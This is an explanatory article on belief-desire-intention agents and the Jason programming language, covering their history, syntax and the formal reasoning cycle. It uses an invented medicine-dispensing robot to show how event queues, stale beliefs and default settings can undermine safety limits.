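# Belief-desire-intention agents and the Jason language: how they choose what to do, and what this means for safety

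## What is a belief-desire-intention agent, and what does a Jason program contain?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses its actions by consulting explicit records it keeps of what it takes to be true (its beliefs), what it should bring about (its desires, or goals) and which goals it has committed to pursuing (its intentions). Most BDI agents pick a course of action from a library of plans that a programmer wrote beforehand, rather than working one out from scratch. The design came from philosophy and artificial intelligence research in the 1980s, and engineers have since applied it to air traffic management and to fault diagnosis on the space shuttle. AgentSpeak is a programming language for BDI agents, and its best-known working implementation is Jason, an open-source interpreter written in Java.

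"Belief", "desire" and "intention" are names for parts of a program. Rao and Georgeff (1995) point out in *BDI Agents* that a belief may be a variable, a database entry or a logical expression, and that it carries information only about the *likely* state of the world. Sensor readings can be wrong and conditions change, so a belief can be false, and the agent will still act on it.

### Practical reasoning and the role of intentions

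Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, as opposed to what is the case. In the survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020) follow the philosopher Michael Bratman in dividing it into two steps. The agent first deliberates, deciding which state of affairs to bring about given desires that may conflict. It then uses means-ends reasoning to decide how to bring that state about. For example, a person deliberates when deciding to read a certain book today, and uses means-ends reasoning to work out whether to borrow it or buy it.

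Beliefs and desires alone may not be enough for both steps, because a real agent needs time to compute what to do. In classical decision theory, an agent computes the expected utility of each course of action open to it (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) and chooses the one with the highest. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, allow that this may be a plausible model of an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. But the longer a real agent deliberates, the greater the chance that the world will change in a way that undermines the assumptions it began with.

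Rao and Georgeff considered what an agent should do when its environment changes while the agent is carrying out a course of action. If it follows decision theory and reruns its whole choice, it uses time it could have spent acting, and the environment may change again during the calculation. If it runs to completion like a conventional program, it may finish a job that no longer serves its purpose. Rao and Georgeff proposed storing the chosen course of action, called the intention, as a separate component of the agent's state and reconsidering it only when something significant happens.

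This argument applies where the world changes about as fast as the agent can compute, and Rao and Georgeff explicitly assume that the agent can recognise a potentially significant change instantaneously. The case for a separate record of intentions is weaker where recomputing takes almost no time, or where the main difficulty is noticing that a change matters. Rao and Georgeff claim that an agent in the settings their argument covers needs all three attitudes, but they leave open whether three are enough.

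Bratman's theory describes what an intention does once an agent has it. He published the theory in 1987 in the book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* and brought it into AI a year later with David Israel and Martha Pollack. An intention persists, and the agent tends not to reconsider it without some reason. It also gives the agent problems to solve, because an agent that intends an end must at some point settle on means. Bratman and colleagues call this requirement means-end coherence: over time, the agent has to fill in its plan with sub-plans at least as extensive as it believes necessary for success. Someone who intends to read a book can therefore think about libraries and bookshops without considering everything they could do today.

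An intention also rules out options, because an agent's plans should be consistent with each other and with its beliefs. An agent that plans to attend a meeting need not consider anything that would make it miss the meeting. Whether plans are consistent depends on how detailed they are. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book that leaves the payment method open, since the agent could use a credit card. This is one reason to leave plans partial. Another is that the agent cannot foresee the circumstances in which it will carry them out, so working out the details early often wastes effort.

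In the architecture that Bratman and colleagues sketch, a compatibility filter rules out some options, and only the rest go on to full deliberation. The filter has to use much less computation than the deliberation it saves. A designer could, for instance, have it compare only the times and places of two activities. Such a filter will sometimes let through an incompatible option and sometimes block a compatible one, and Bratman and colleagues accept these errors in exchange for speed.

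An agent whose filter could never be overridden would be dangerously inflexible, so a second mechanism lists the conditions under which the agent considers an incompatible option anyway. An imaginary repair robot, Rosie, illustrates this. Rosie sets out to fix a dead video display and brings a replacement tube, but finds on arrival that someone has turned the contrast down. It reconsiders, turns the contrast up and saves the tube, so caution is worthwhile here. In another version, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable. After long deliberation it chooses repair, which is slightly better than replacement, but it would have done better overall to fit the new tube straight away and move on to its next job. In a third version, a spare tube of a different kind is lying beside the terminal and Rosie ignores it. Whether this boldness is worthwhile depends on how good the spare is and what else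 Rosie could have done with the time.

Bratman and colleagues conclude that no override mechanism gets every case right. If a designer reduces wasted reconsideration, the agent will more often carry on when it should have stopped, and the reverse is also true. They support this with constructed cases and no experiments, but the trade-off follows from the set-up, because an agent that could tell in advance exactly when deliberation would change its mind for the better would not need to deliberate. In Rosie's case a wrong setting wastes a tube or some time, but in a robot that handles medicines, the same setting determines how long the robot continues with a plan after the facts have changed.

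### From the Procedural Reasoning System to Jason

Engineers were building systems of this kind before the 1988 paper. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, described the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which they developed at the research institute SRI International and tested on a mobile robot named Flakey. In their scenario, the robot is an astronaut's assistant on a space station. While fetching a wrench, it detects a warning light for one of the station's jets. It gives the fault priority, deals with it, and then resumes the errand. Flakey showed much of this behaviour, including the navigation and the handling of the malfunction.

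PRS already had the parts that a Jason programmer works with: a database of current beliefs, a set of goals, a library of procedures and a stack of the procedures in progress, which served as its intentions. Each procedure had a body that set out its steps and an invocation condition that stated when it was useful. Two pieces of notation have also lasted: `(! p)`, which described behaviour that ends with `p` true, and `(? p)`, which described the result of a successful test for `p`.

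Eight years later, Rao and Georgeff described the general pattern as an abstract loop. At the start of each round, an option generator reads a queue of events and returns a list of possible responses. A deliberation step selects some of these and adds them to the agent's intentions. The agent then carries out an atomic action if one is due and collects new external events. Finally, it drops the goals and intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible.

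The loop is faithful to BDI theory, but nobody could run it as it stands because it requires the agent to draw every logical consequence of its beliefs, desires and intentions, which no algorithm can do. Rao and Georgeff therefore gave up some expressive power. Their practical agents hold only simple statements about the present state of the world, with no "either/or" or "if/then". The agents store their know-how as plans and represent each intention as a stack, with the plan for a subgoal on top of the plan that called for it. Jason somewhat relaxes the restriction to simple statements and keeps the plans and stacks.

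The main application in the 1995 paper is OASIS, an air traffic management system that was then being tested on live radar data at Sydney airport. It gave each arriving aircraft its own agent and added several that worked on the traffic as a whole, such as a wind modeller and a sequencer, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once. The sequencer illustrates commitment. After computing a landing order, it kept to that order until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could no longer make its assigned time. If the wind shifted but every aircraft could still land on schedule, the sequencer did not recalculate, although under classical decision theory it would have. The trials ran in parallel with normal operations, so they are evidence that the design could keep pace with real traffic, but weaker evidence of how it would have performed if it had been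 managing that traffic.

In 1996 Rao drew on experience with PRS and its successor dMARS to create AgentSpeak(L), a small logic-based language for theoretical work. Jason, developed by Jomi Hübner and Rafael Bordini, turned it into a language people could program in. Hübner dates the first release to 6 January 2004. One of the gaps they filled was perception. According to *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025), AgentSpeak itself has no mechanism for updating beliefs, whereas a Jason agent updates its beliefs from what it perceives.

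The current release is version 3.3. According to the release notes of Jason (2024), it came out on 21 February 2024, moved to Java 21 and added a lighter kind of thread that lets one machine run thousands of agents. Maven Central's *jason-interpreter* download page still showed that version in August 2026, though Ecosyste.ms' *Jason* entry records changes to the code as late as December 2025. Research on the form of plans also continues. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) puts reactive rules inside plans, so that a change in beliefs can trigger a response within an intention that is already running.

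### How to read a Jason program

A Jason program lists some initial beliefs, perhaps some initial goals, and a set of plans. Each entry ends with a full stop. The notation borrows from the logic programming language Prolog. Names that begin with a capital letter are variables and all other names are constants, so `dose(P)` means a dose for anyone and `dose(ana)` means a dose for Ana.

Beliefs are statements such as `red(box1)`. Jason records the source of each belief in square brackets after it. In Boissier's lecture course *Multi-Agent Coordination* (2023), an agent called Tom holds `red(box1)[source(percept)]`, which came from a sensor, and `friend(bob,alice)[source(bob)]`, which came from another agent. When one of the agent's own plans adds a belief, Jason marks it `source(self)`, and programmers call it a mental note. A plan can use the source to treat what the agent has sensed differently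 from what other agents have told it.

Jason also distinguishes between lacking a belief and believing the opposite. `not raining` holds when the agent has no belief that it is raining, while `~raining` holds only when the agent believes that it is not raining. Boissier gives the example of an agent about to leave home. If it believes `~raining`, it opens the curtains, and if it believes neither `raining` nor `~raining`, it sends a message to ask its mother. If a programmer writes `not` where `~` was needed, the agent will act as if it believed the condition false when it only lacks information.

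Goals are written like beliefs with a prefix. An exclamation mark indicates an achievement goal, so `!write(book)` is the goal of writing a book. A question mark indicates a test goal, which requests information, so `?publisher(P)` looks for a publisher among the agent's beliefs and gives `P` the value it finds. Boissier's slides define goals in general as states of affairs that the agent wants to bring about. De Silva and colleagues describe Jason's treatment of achievement goals more exactly as procedural, meaning that a goal is something to do. Jason does not automatically check the agent's beliefs to see whether the intended state has come about, so a programmer who wants that check has to write it into the plans.

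All behaviour comes from plans, and every plan has the same form:

```
trigger : context <- body.
```

The trigger is the event to which the plan responds. A plus sign means that something has appeared and a minus sign that it has gone, so `+b` is the event of gaining the belief `b`, `-b` that of losing it, and `+!g` that of acquiring the goal `g`. (`-!g` marks the failure of a goal.) The context, after the colon, is a condition that must follow from the agent's beliefs when it chooses the plan. The body, after the arrow, lists the steps, and semicolons separate them. The most common kinds of step are these:

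| Step in the body | Effect |
|---|---|
| `open(door)` | External action: the agent does something in its environment |
| `.print(X)` | Internal action, marked by the dot: code that runs as part of the agent's own reasoning |
| `!g` | Sets a subgoal; the plan continues once the agent has achieved it |
| `!!g` | Sets a separate goal; the plan continues without waiting |
| `?b` | Looks up a belief and fills in its variables |
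| `+b` and `-b` | Add a mental note, or remove one |
| `-+b` | Replaces the old version of a mental note with a new one |

A small invented program shows how the pieces fit together. It controls a care robot that hands out medicine from a locked cabinet and must not exceed a daily limit.

```
limit(4).
given(3).

+!dose(P) : given(N) & limit(L) & N < L
   <- open(cabinet); take(dose); close(cabinet); hand(P);
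      ?given(M); -+given(M+1).

+!dose(P) : true
   <- .send(nurse,tell,refused(P)).
```

The first two lines are beliefs that the limit is four doses a day and that the robot has given three so far. The program keeps one count for everybody, which is adequate if the robot looks after a single patient. Both plans have the trigger `+!dose(P)`, which occurs when the robot acquires the goal of giving someone a dose. That goal can come from another agent. If the nurse's software sends the robot an `achieve` message with the content `dose(ana)`, Jason adds the goal and records the nurse as its source.

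The first plan's context has three conditions joined by `&` ("and"). Jason matches `given(N)` against the belief `given(3)`, which sets `N` to 3, and `limit(L)` against `limit(4)`, which sets `L` to 4. It then tests whether `N` is less than `L`. Because 3 is less than 4, the context holds and the plan is available.

The body begins with four external actions, in which the robot opens the cabinet, takes a dose, closes the cabinet and hands the dose to the patient. `?given(M)` then looks up the count again, because `N` still has the value from when Jason examined the context and the belief may have changed since. The last step, `-+given(M+1)`, replaces the old count with `M+1`. After giving Ana a dose, the robot therefore believes `given(4)`.

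The second plan's context is `true`, so it always holds. The plan's only step, `.send(nurse,tell,refused(P))`, sends a message to the agent called `nurse`. The word `tell` marks the content as information, which becomes a belief of the receiver on arrival, labelled with the sender's name. The nurse's agent then believes `refused(ana)`, with the robot as the source. Once the count reaches four, the first plan's context fails and only the second plan applies. Below four, both contexts hold, and the interpreter's selection rule determines whether Ana gets the medicine or the nurse gets the message.

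The program enforces the dose limit by comparing two beliefs, so the robot's safety depends on those beliefs being correct. If the belief `given` were missing, the first context would fail and the robot would refuse, which is the safer mistake. If the count were too low, the robot would hand out a fifth dose even though every line of the program had worked as written. In normal running, the count is a mental note that no sensor confirms. Jason also counts `dose(ana)` as achieved once the plan has run to its end, whether or not Ana has swallowed anything, because the goal is procedural.

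### Why the plans come first

A different kind of agent would be given a description of each action and its effects, and would work out a sequence of actions that leads to the goal each time. Georgeff and Lansky gave several reasons not to rely on this. The number of possible sequences that the planning methods of the time searched grew exponentially, and systems using these methods finished the search before acting, however urgent the situation. Much of the information an agent needs to choose well also becomes available only after it has started acting. For example, a driver heading for the airport finds out which lane to take when the lanes come into view. And people seldom work out procedures from first principles; they learn them or hear them from others. Georgeff and Lansky therefore argued that an agent should have a stock of "precompiled procedural knowledge", though they thought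 it desirable that the agent could plan from first principles as well.

Rao and Georgeff made a similar argument against an agent that would use logical proof to work out what it ought to do next. There is no upper limit on how long a proof can take, so the agent could be delayed for any length of time before it acts. They thought theorem provers were useful offline, where an engineer can reason about the agent's behaviour without delaying the agent.

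Both arguments concern speed and reflect the hardware and algorithms of the 1980s and 1990s. Faster planners weaken them, and de Silva and colleagues list generating new plans at run time as a direction for further work. Rao and Georgeff also made an argument about maintenance, which does not depend on machine speed. Since each plan is triggered by an event or a goal, a programmer can add plans for new situations without rewriting the existing ones. They report that replacing FORTRAN rules with plans in an air combat simulator cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. This is the developers' own figure for a single system, but such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

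Although the programmer writes the plans in advance, the agent chooses among them as it runs. A plan body can contain subgoals, and the agent chooses a plan for each subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal, based on its beliefs at that time. If the care robot's first plan said `!open(cabinet)` instead of `open(cabinet)`, the programmer could supply one plan for a cabinet with a keypad and another for a cabinet with a key, and the robot would choose between them at the cabinet door. This is how Jason implements Bratman's partial plans, in which an agent decides what to achieve before it decides how.

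The plan library can also change while the agent runs. An agent can add plans to its own library with the internal action `.add_plan`, and it can send a plan to another agent in a `tellHow` message. The program text therefore lists all of an agent's plans only if the agent neither adds plans nor accepts them from elsewhere.

Within those bounds, the programmer who writes the plan library decides which options exist. An aircraft in OASIS could arrive on time in many ways, such as by flying low at full speed, but the aircraft agents' plans contained only the trajectories that used the least fuel, so the agents could not choose a wasteful route. For the same reason, the care robot cannot respond to a request its programmer did not foresee. If asked to fetch a glass of water, it would do nothing, because neither of its two plans has a matching trigger.

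## What happens in one Jason reasoning cycle?

A Jason agent repeats a loop called the reasoning cycle. In each cycle it reads its sensors and messages, chooses a plan for one event, and runs one step of one intention. To choose the plan, it searches for one whose trigger matches the event, and this search finds nothing when someone asks the care robot for a glass of water.

The FAQ published by Jason contains about the smallest agent that completes a cycle. Its program has two plans:

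```
+x(N) : N < 3  <- do(0).
+x(N) : N >= 3 <- do(50).
```

The agent perceives `x(10)`. Jason adds this as a belief, which creates the event `+x(10)`. Both plans have a matching trigger, but 10 is not less than 3, so only the second plan's context holds. Jason makes that plan an intention and runs its only step, and the agent outputs `do(50)`.

Most agents have several events and intentions waiting at once, so the order of operations matters. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) sets out this order as formal rules for AgentSpeak. *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* (Bordini and Hübner, 2010) changes and adds rules to cover features that only Jason has. Such rules make up an operational semantics, in which each rule specifies the new state the interpreter moves to if the agent's current state meets certain conditions.

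### The agent's state and the rules for choosing a plan

Vieira and colleagues describe an agent at any moment by a configuration, `⟨ag, C, M, T, s⟩`:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| `ag` | The agent's beliefs, `bs`, and its plans, `ps` |
| `C = ⟨I, E, A⟩` | The circumstance: intentions, events, and actions to perform in the environment |
| `M = ⟨In, Out, SI⟩` | The inbox, the outbox, and the intentions that are waiting for a reply |
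| `T = ⟨R, Ap, ι, ε, ρ⟩` | Working notes for the current cycle: the relevant plans, the applicable plans, and the intention, event and plan under consideration |
| `s` | The current step of the cycle |

A subscript denotes one component, so `C_E` is the set of events. Each event is a pair `⟨te, i⟩`, in which `te` is the triggering event and `i` is the intention that produced it. An external event has no such intention, so `⊤` takes the place of `i`. A request for Ana's medicine therefore enters the set as `⟨+!dose(ana), ⊤⟩`.

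The step `s` starts at `ProcMsg` (process a message) and ends at `ClrInt` (clear finished intentions). The table below gives the main rules up to the point where the agent has an intention to run. A prime marks the new value of a component, and the `S` functions are the replaceable selection functions.

| Step | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `ProcMsg`, for an `achieve` message | `C_E′ = C_E ∪ {⟨+!at, ⊤⟩}` | Add the requested goal `at` to the events, with no intention attached |
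| `SelEv` | `S_E(C_E) = ⟨te, i⟩`; `C_E′ = C_E \ {⟨te, i⟩}` | Pick one event and take it out of the set |
| `RelPl` | `T_R′ = RelPlans(ag_ps, te)` | Collect the plans whose trigger matches the event |
| `ApplPl` | `T_Ap′ = AppPlans(ag_bs, T_R)` | Keep the plans whose context follows from the beliefs |
| `SelAppl` | `S_Ap(T_Ap) = (p, θ)`; `T_ρ′ = (p, θ)` | Pick one of these plans |
| `AddIM`, external event | `C_I′ = C_I ∪ {[pθ]}` | Start a new intention that contains only this plan |
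| `AddIM`, internal event | `C_I′ = C_I ∪ {i[pθ]}` | Put the plan on top of the intention that produced the event |
| `SelInt` | `S_I(C_I) = i`; `T_ι′ = i` | Pick one intention to run |

If there are no events to select, the cycle jumps from `SelEv` to `SelInt`, so the agent carries on with its existing intentions. If there are no intentions either, the cycle starts again.

### How percepts and messages become events

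Vieira and colleagues leave perception out of their rules and assign it to the software around the interpreter. In Jason, a method called `perceive` obtains a list of percepts, which are logical statements that the programmer's code has translated from sensor data. A belief update function then compares this list with the beliefs that came from earlier perception. Williams explains in *The Jason Interpreter* that the default function adds every percept that the agent does not yet believe and removes every perceptual belief that is no longer in the list. Each change creates an external event. When a red box comes into view, the event is `⟨+colour(box1,red)[source(percept)], ⊤⟩`, and when the box disappears, the event is the same but with a minus sign. Mental notes such as `given(3)` stay because they did not come from a sensor.

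This method treats anything the sensors fail to report as gone. If someone walks between the camera and the box, the agent drops its belief about the box and regains it a moment later, and each change produces an event. The comparison also takes time because it goes through all of these beliefs. According to Jason's release notes, version 2.0 reduced the comparison's running time from quadratic to linear in the amount of data.

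A designer can make the agent perceive its environment less often. The 2007 Jason manual describes a setting, `nrcbp`, that controls how many reasoning cycles the agent runs before it perceives again. The default is one. A higher number saves time in an environment that changes little, but the agent then chooses plans using older information.

At `ProcMsg`, the agent takes one message from its inbox, by default the oldest. A social acceptance function, `SocAcc`, checks the message's sender, type and content, and returns true or false. If it returns false, the agent discards the message. If it returns true, a `tell` message adds its belief and an event, and an `achieve` message adds a goal event, as in the table.

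The designer is supposed to write `SocAcc`. The default in the 2007 manual returns true for every message, and a comment in the code describes the result as a "docile and benevolent agent". With that default, a request for a dose from any agent that can message the care robot becomes an event. Vieira and colleagues point out that the response then depends on the plan library, which can include plans that refuse the request. But neither of the care robot's plans checks who sent the request, so in this program the dose limit is the only restriction on a stranger's request for medicine from the cabinet.

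### Which event comes first, and what a backlog does to an alarm

The event selection function `S_E` takes one event per cycle. The manual's default code removes the first event from a queue, so the agent handles events in the order they arrived. But perception can add any number of events in a cycle, and if more than one arrives per cycle on average, the queue keeps growing.

Suppose the care robot also watches for falls, and the ward's sensors produce three events per cycle for which it has plans. After 100 cycles, 300 events have arrived, the robot has handled 100, and 200 are waiting. If Ana falls now, the event `+fallen(ana)` joins the back of the queue, and the robot doesn't look for a plan to handle it until 200 cycles later. If a cycle takes a tenth of a second, that is a delay of 20 seconds.

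Once the robot finds a plan, it may have to wait again, because each subgoal in the plan is also an event and joins the same queue. If the plan for a fall is `!stop_moving; !call(nurse)`, the first subgoal joins at cycle 300, behind 600 other events, and waits another minute. The second joins at about cycle 900, behind 1,800 events, and waits three more minutes. The robot therefore starts working out how to call the nurse more than four minutes after the fall, even though its program contains the right plan and Jason has worked as specified. If the programmer had written the call as a direct action, `call(nurse)`, at the start of the plan, the robot would have called after 20 seconds, or slightly later if other intentions were also waiting to run.

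The belief `fallen(ana)` enters the belief base as soon as the robot perceives the fall, even if the event `+fallen(ana)` has to wait. A plan with `not fallen(P)` in its context therefore stops being applicable at once. This affects only later choices, because Jason does not test the context again once a plan is running. If someone helps Ana up while the event is waiting, the robot still handles it, unless the programmer has repeated the condition in the plan's context, as in `+fallen(P) : fallen(P)`.

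An order to stop is delayed in a similar way. In the rules of Vieira and colleagues, an `unachieve` message, which asks the agent to drop a goal, waits in the inbox while the agent processes earlier messages, one per cycle. It then becomes an event, as an `achieve` message does, and waits among the other events.

Under the formal rules, the agent discards an event with no matching plan and returns to `SelEv` to pick another in the same cycle. An event that matches a plan but has no applicable one uses up the cycle. If that event is external, the `events` setting described in the manual determines what happens next: `discard` deletes it, `requeue` puts it at the end of the queue, and `retrieve` calls the plan selection function anyway, so that the agent can, for example, ask others for a plan. With `requeue`, an event whose matching plans never become applicable keeps returning to the queue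 and uses up a cycle each time it is selected.

The usual remedy is to replace `S_E`. The programmer writes the new function in Java and names its class in the project file. Charles University's course page *AgentSpeak* describes an example agent that gives the discovery of new gold the highest priority, so that it can react quickly. For the care robot, the function would also have to recognise the subgoals of the fall plan, or they would go to the back of the queue as before. It can recognise them because each event carries the intention that produced it. But ordinary events may wait forever if urgent ones keep coming, and someone has to decide beforehand which events are urgent.

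### From the event to a list of options

Once Jason has an event, it looks for relevant plans. Vieira and colleagues define them as follows:

```
RelPlans(ps, te) = { (p, θ) : p is in ps, and {te} ⊨ TrEv(p)θ }
```

`TrEv(p)` is the trigger of plan `p`, and `θ` (theta) is a substitution, which assigns values to variables. The symbol `⊨` means "has as a logical consequence". The definition gives every plan whose trigger is the same as the event once the trigger's variables have suitable values, together with those values. For `+!dose(ana)`, both of the care robot's plans are relevant, with `θ` setting `P` to `ana`.

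Matching also depends on sources. Every source named in a plan's trigger must be among the sources of the event, though the event may have others. A trigger that names no source matches events from any source. If the programmer changes the first plan's trigger to `+!dose(P)[source(nurse)]`, that plan is relevant only to requests from the nurse. Sources named in a plan's context are checked the same way. Vieira and colleagues give the example of a plan that requires the agent to have seen a drowning person for itself. The belief `drowning(man)[percept,passerby]` meets this requirement because perception is one of its two sources. A plan that requires two witnesses to someone's cheating is not applicable if only one of them has reported it.

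The second definition filters the relevant plans, `R`, using the beliefs:

```
AppPlans(bs, R) = { (p, θ′∘θ) : (p, θ) is in R, and bs ⊨ Ctxt(p)θθ′ }
```

`Ctxt(p)` is the plan's context. Jason fills in the values it already has from the trigger, `θ`, and looks for further values, `θ′`, that make the context follow from the beliefs. The expression `θ′∘θ` combines the two sets of values. For the care robot's first plan, `θ′` supplies `N` and `L`. The second plan needs no further values, so both plans are applicable when three doses have been given.

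By definition, `AppPlans` contains one option for each way a plan's context could hold, for instance one for each of two cabinets the robot knows of. According to the manual, though, the Jason interpreter normally includes only the first way it finds for each plan, unless the programmer labels the plan `all_unifs`. Without that label, a selection function that should pick the nearest cabinet will not receive the alternatives.

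`S_Ap` then picks one option, by default the first in the list. In the care robot's program, the first option is the plan for handing out the medicine.

### New stacks and growing stacks

Jason adds the chosen plan to an intention, which is a stack of plans. If the event was external, the plan starts a new stack, and if it was internal, the plan goes on top of the stack that produced the event.

In an example from Jason's guide to concurrency, an agent has a plan that responds to any belief `b(X)` by repeatedly printing a greeting to `X`. When the agent perceives `b(a)`, `b(b)` and `b(c)`, it gets three events and therefore three new stacks, or intentions, which take turns printing. Messages that delegate a goal also start new intentions, as do the goals in the initial program and the `!!` operator.

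In the 2007 rules, a change to a mental note produces an external event, which starts a new intention. Jason lets the programmer choose how the agent responds through a setting called `intBels`. With `newFocus`, the agent responds in a separate intention. With `sameFocus`, the response goes on top of the plan that made the note, and that plan has to wait for the response to finish.

### Running one step and waiting for the result

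After `S_I` has picked an intention, Jason runs the first step in the body of the intention's top plan. Slides from Czech Technical University list six kinds of step: environment actions, achievement goals, test goals, mental notes, internal actions and expressions. The next table gives the main rules, where `i` is the chosen intention and `h` is the rest of the plan body.

| Situation | Formula | Meaning |
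|---|---|---|
| Subgoal `!at` | `C_E′ = C_E ∪ {⟨+!at, i⟩}`; `C_I′ = C_I \ {i}` | Create an event that carries the whole intention, and take the intention out of the set that can run |
| Test goal `?at`, answer found | The body becomes `hθ`, where `bs ⊨ atθ` | Look up a matching belief and use its values in the rest of the plan |
| New mental note `+b` | `bs′ = bs + b[self]`; `C_E′ = C_E ∪ {⟨+b[self], ⊤⟩}` | Add the belief and an event for it |
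| Action `a` has succeeded | `C_A′ = C_A \ {⟨a, i⟩}`; `C_I′ = C_I ∪ {i′[te : ct ← h]}` | Return the intention to the set that can run, without the completed action |
| Last plan in an intention is finished | `C_I′ = C_I \ {i}` | Delete the intention |
| Plan for a subgoal is finished | `C_I′ = (C_I \ {i}) ∪ {k[(head′ ← h)θ]}` | Remove that plan and the subgoal it served, and pass its values to the plan below (`head′` is the trigger and context of that plan, and `k` is whatever lies beneath it) |

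An intention with an unanswered subgoal is therefore not in `C_I`. It is stored in the event, and `S_I` cannot choose it until the agent has picked a plan for the subgoal. The subgoal stays in the plan body until that plan has finished. Similarly, if no belief answers a test goal, the agent creates an event `+?at`, in case the programmer has written a plan for getting the information.

Bordini and Hübner changed the rules so that an intention waits for the result of its action. In the 2007 rules, the interpreter adds the action to `C_A`, deletes it from the plan body and leaves the intention ready to run, so the care robot could reach for a dose while the cabinet door was still moving. In the 2010 rules, `C_A` holds pairs `⟨a, i⟩` of an action and its intention, and the intention stays there until the environment returns a result. A new step, `ProcAct`, then lets the intention continue if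 the action succeeded or creates a failure event if it failed.

While one intention waits, the agent can work on the others. `ProcAct` handles every report that has come in, so reports do not queue up as events do. But if no report arrives for an action, its intention waits indefinitely. The sender of an `ask` message can also have an intention stuck waiting for an answer. Vieira and colleagues note that the surrounding software may have to detect a missing reply and create an event for it. Since version 1.3.10b, Jason programmers have also been able to put a time limit on a subgoal. For example, `!g[hard_deadline(3000)]` produces a failure event if the agent has not finished `g` after three seconds.

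### One dose, cycle by cycle

To show a stack growing, the trace below uses the version of the care robot that treats opening the cabinet as a subgoal. Its first plan begins with `!open(cabinet)`, and the program has one more belief and one more plan:

```
keypad(cabinet).

+!open(cabinet) : keypad(cabinet)
   <- enter(code); pull(door).
```

The nurse's request is in the inbox at the start, and no other events arrive. Every action succeeds in the cycle in which it starts, except the door action, which takes until the next cycle. The beliefs `limit(4)` and `keypad(cabinet)` do not change, so the table shows only the count.

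| Cycle | Event handled | Step run | Count | Intention at the end of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `+!dose(ana)`, external | `!open(cabinet)` | `given(3)` | Dose plan, inside the new event `+!open(cabinet)` |
| 2 | `+!open(cabinet)`, internal | `enter(code)` | `given(3)` | Keypad plan, next step `pull(door)`, on top of dose plan |
| 3 | None | `pull(door)` | `given(3)` | The same two plans, waiting for the door |
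| 4 | None | None; the door reports success | `given(3)` | Dose plan, next step `take(dose)` |
| 5 | None | `take(dose)` | `given(3)` | Dose plan, next step `close(cabinet)` |
| 6 | None | `close(cabinet)` | `given(3)` | Dose plan, next step `hand(ana)` |
| 7 | None | `hand(ana)` | `given(3)` | Dose plan, next step `?given(M)` |
| 8 | None | `?given(M)`, which sets `M` to 3 | `given(3)` | Dose plan, next step `-+given(M+1)` |
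| 9 | None | `-+given(M+1)` | `given(4)` | None |
| 10 | `-given(3)` and `+given(4)`, both discarded | None | `given(4)` | None |

In cycle 4 the keypad plan has no steps left, so `ClrInt` removes it together with the subgoal `!open(cabinet)`. The two events in cycle 10 come from the change to the count. The robot has no plans for them, so the rules let it discard both in one cycle.

The robot tests the dose limit in cycle 1 but does not update the count until cycle 9. If a second request for Ana arrives in cycle 3, the context test also matches `given(3)`, so the robot starts another dose and Ana ends up with five. The final count will correctly be `given(5)`, because `?given(M)` looks up the latest value, but by then the robot has exceeded the limit. A programmer who reads the two plans as a single check followed by a single dose will miss this, because the program text does not show the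 delay between the check and the dose.

In cycle 4, the trace also assumes that the interpreter checks for reports in every cycle, as a working one must, but the published rules do not support this. When no intention can run, the 2007 rule for `SelInt` goes back to the start of the cycle. Bordini and Hübner redirected to `ProcAct` only the rules that used to lead to `ClrInt`, which this one did not. An interpreter that followed the combined rules literally would never detect that the door had opened, and a robot with a single job would hang. The gap is easy to repair, but anyone basing a proof on the formal rules would have to repair it first.

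Some jobs take only one cycle. Vieira and colleagues describe a helicopter robot that sees a fire spreading south and has a plan to tell the ground commander. Matching the trigger sets the direction to `south`, checking the context sets the commander to `r2`, and the plan's only step sends the message.

### Running the stages in sequence or at the same time

Jason groups the steps into three stages. Sensing covers perception and messages, deliberating runs from selecting an event to adding a plan to an intention, and acting covers the remaining steps. The interpreter's reference page for programmers, *Class TransitionSystem*, lists a separate method for each stage. By default, each agent has its own thread (a sequence of instructions that the computer can run alongside others), which repeats the three stages in order.

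A line in the project file changes how often each stage runs. With `Local(threaded,1,1,5)`, the agent senses once, deliberates once and then runs up to five steps. The number of steps cannot exceed the number of intentions, so no intention advances by more than one step per round. Raising the middle number instead lets the agent handle several events per round. With `Local(threaded,1,5,1)`, the three events per cycle in the fall example would no longer build up unless the extra deliberation made each round so long that more than five events arrived. The agent would also sense less often.

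When there are many more agents than processor cores, the agents can share a pool of threads. `Local(pool,4,5)` creates four threads, and each runs up to five cycles of one agent before moving to another. An agent does not sense anything while it waits for a thread, however urgent the situation.

All these configurations are synchronous, meaning that a stage starts only when the previous one has finished. In an asynchronous configuration the stages of a single agent can overlap. The setting `asynch_shared` runs them from one pool of threads, and `asynch` gives each stage its own pool. The agent can then go on sensing during a long deliberation, and it can carry out existing intentions while it forms new ones. (Jason's FAQ also uses the two words for the timing between agents. By default each agent starts its next cycle when it is ready, and in the synchronous mode all of them wait until everyone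 has finished the current one.)

Overlapping stages make the agent harder to reason about. The formal rules change the state one transition at a time, so a belief cannot change halfway through a context test. When deliberating and acting overlap, one intention may be replacing the dose count while the robot tests that count for another request. Jason provides some protection through an interpreter method that postpones a task to the start of the next cycle, mainly so that only the interpreter's own thread changes the circumstance. The internal action `.wait` uses this method. Still, a safety property proved for the sequential cycle does not automatically hold for the asynchronous one. The proof would also have to show that the property holds for every order in which the overlapping stages can read and change the agent's state.

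## How does the agent choose a plan for a goal?

When a goal has more than one applicable plan, Jason's default plan selection function, `S_Ap`, picks the first in the list. *Tutorial 3*, an online exercise for Jason programmers, explains that the list follows the order in which beliefs, plans and rules appear in the agent's file, as in Prolog. Williams likewise describes the default as first in, first out. The order in which a programmer writes the plans therefore sets their priority, even if the programmer didn't intend it to.

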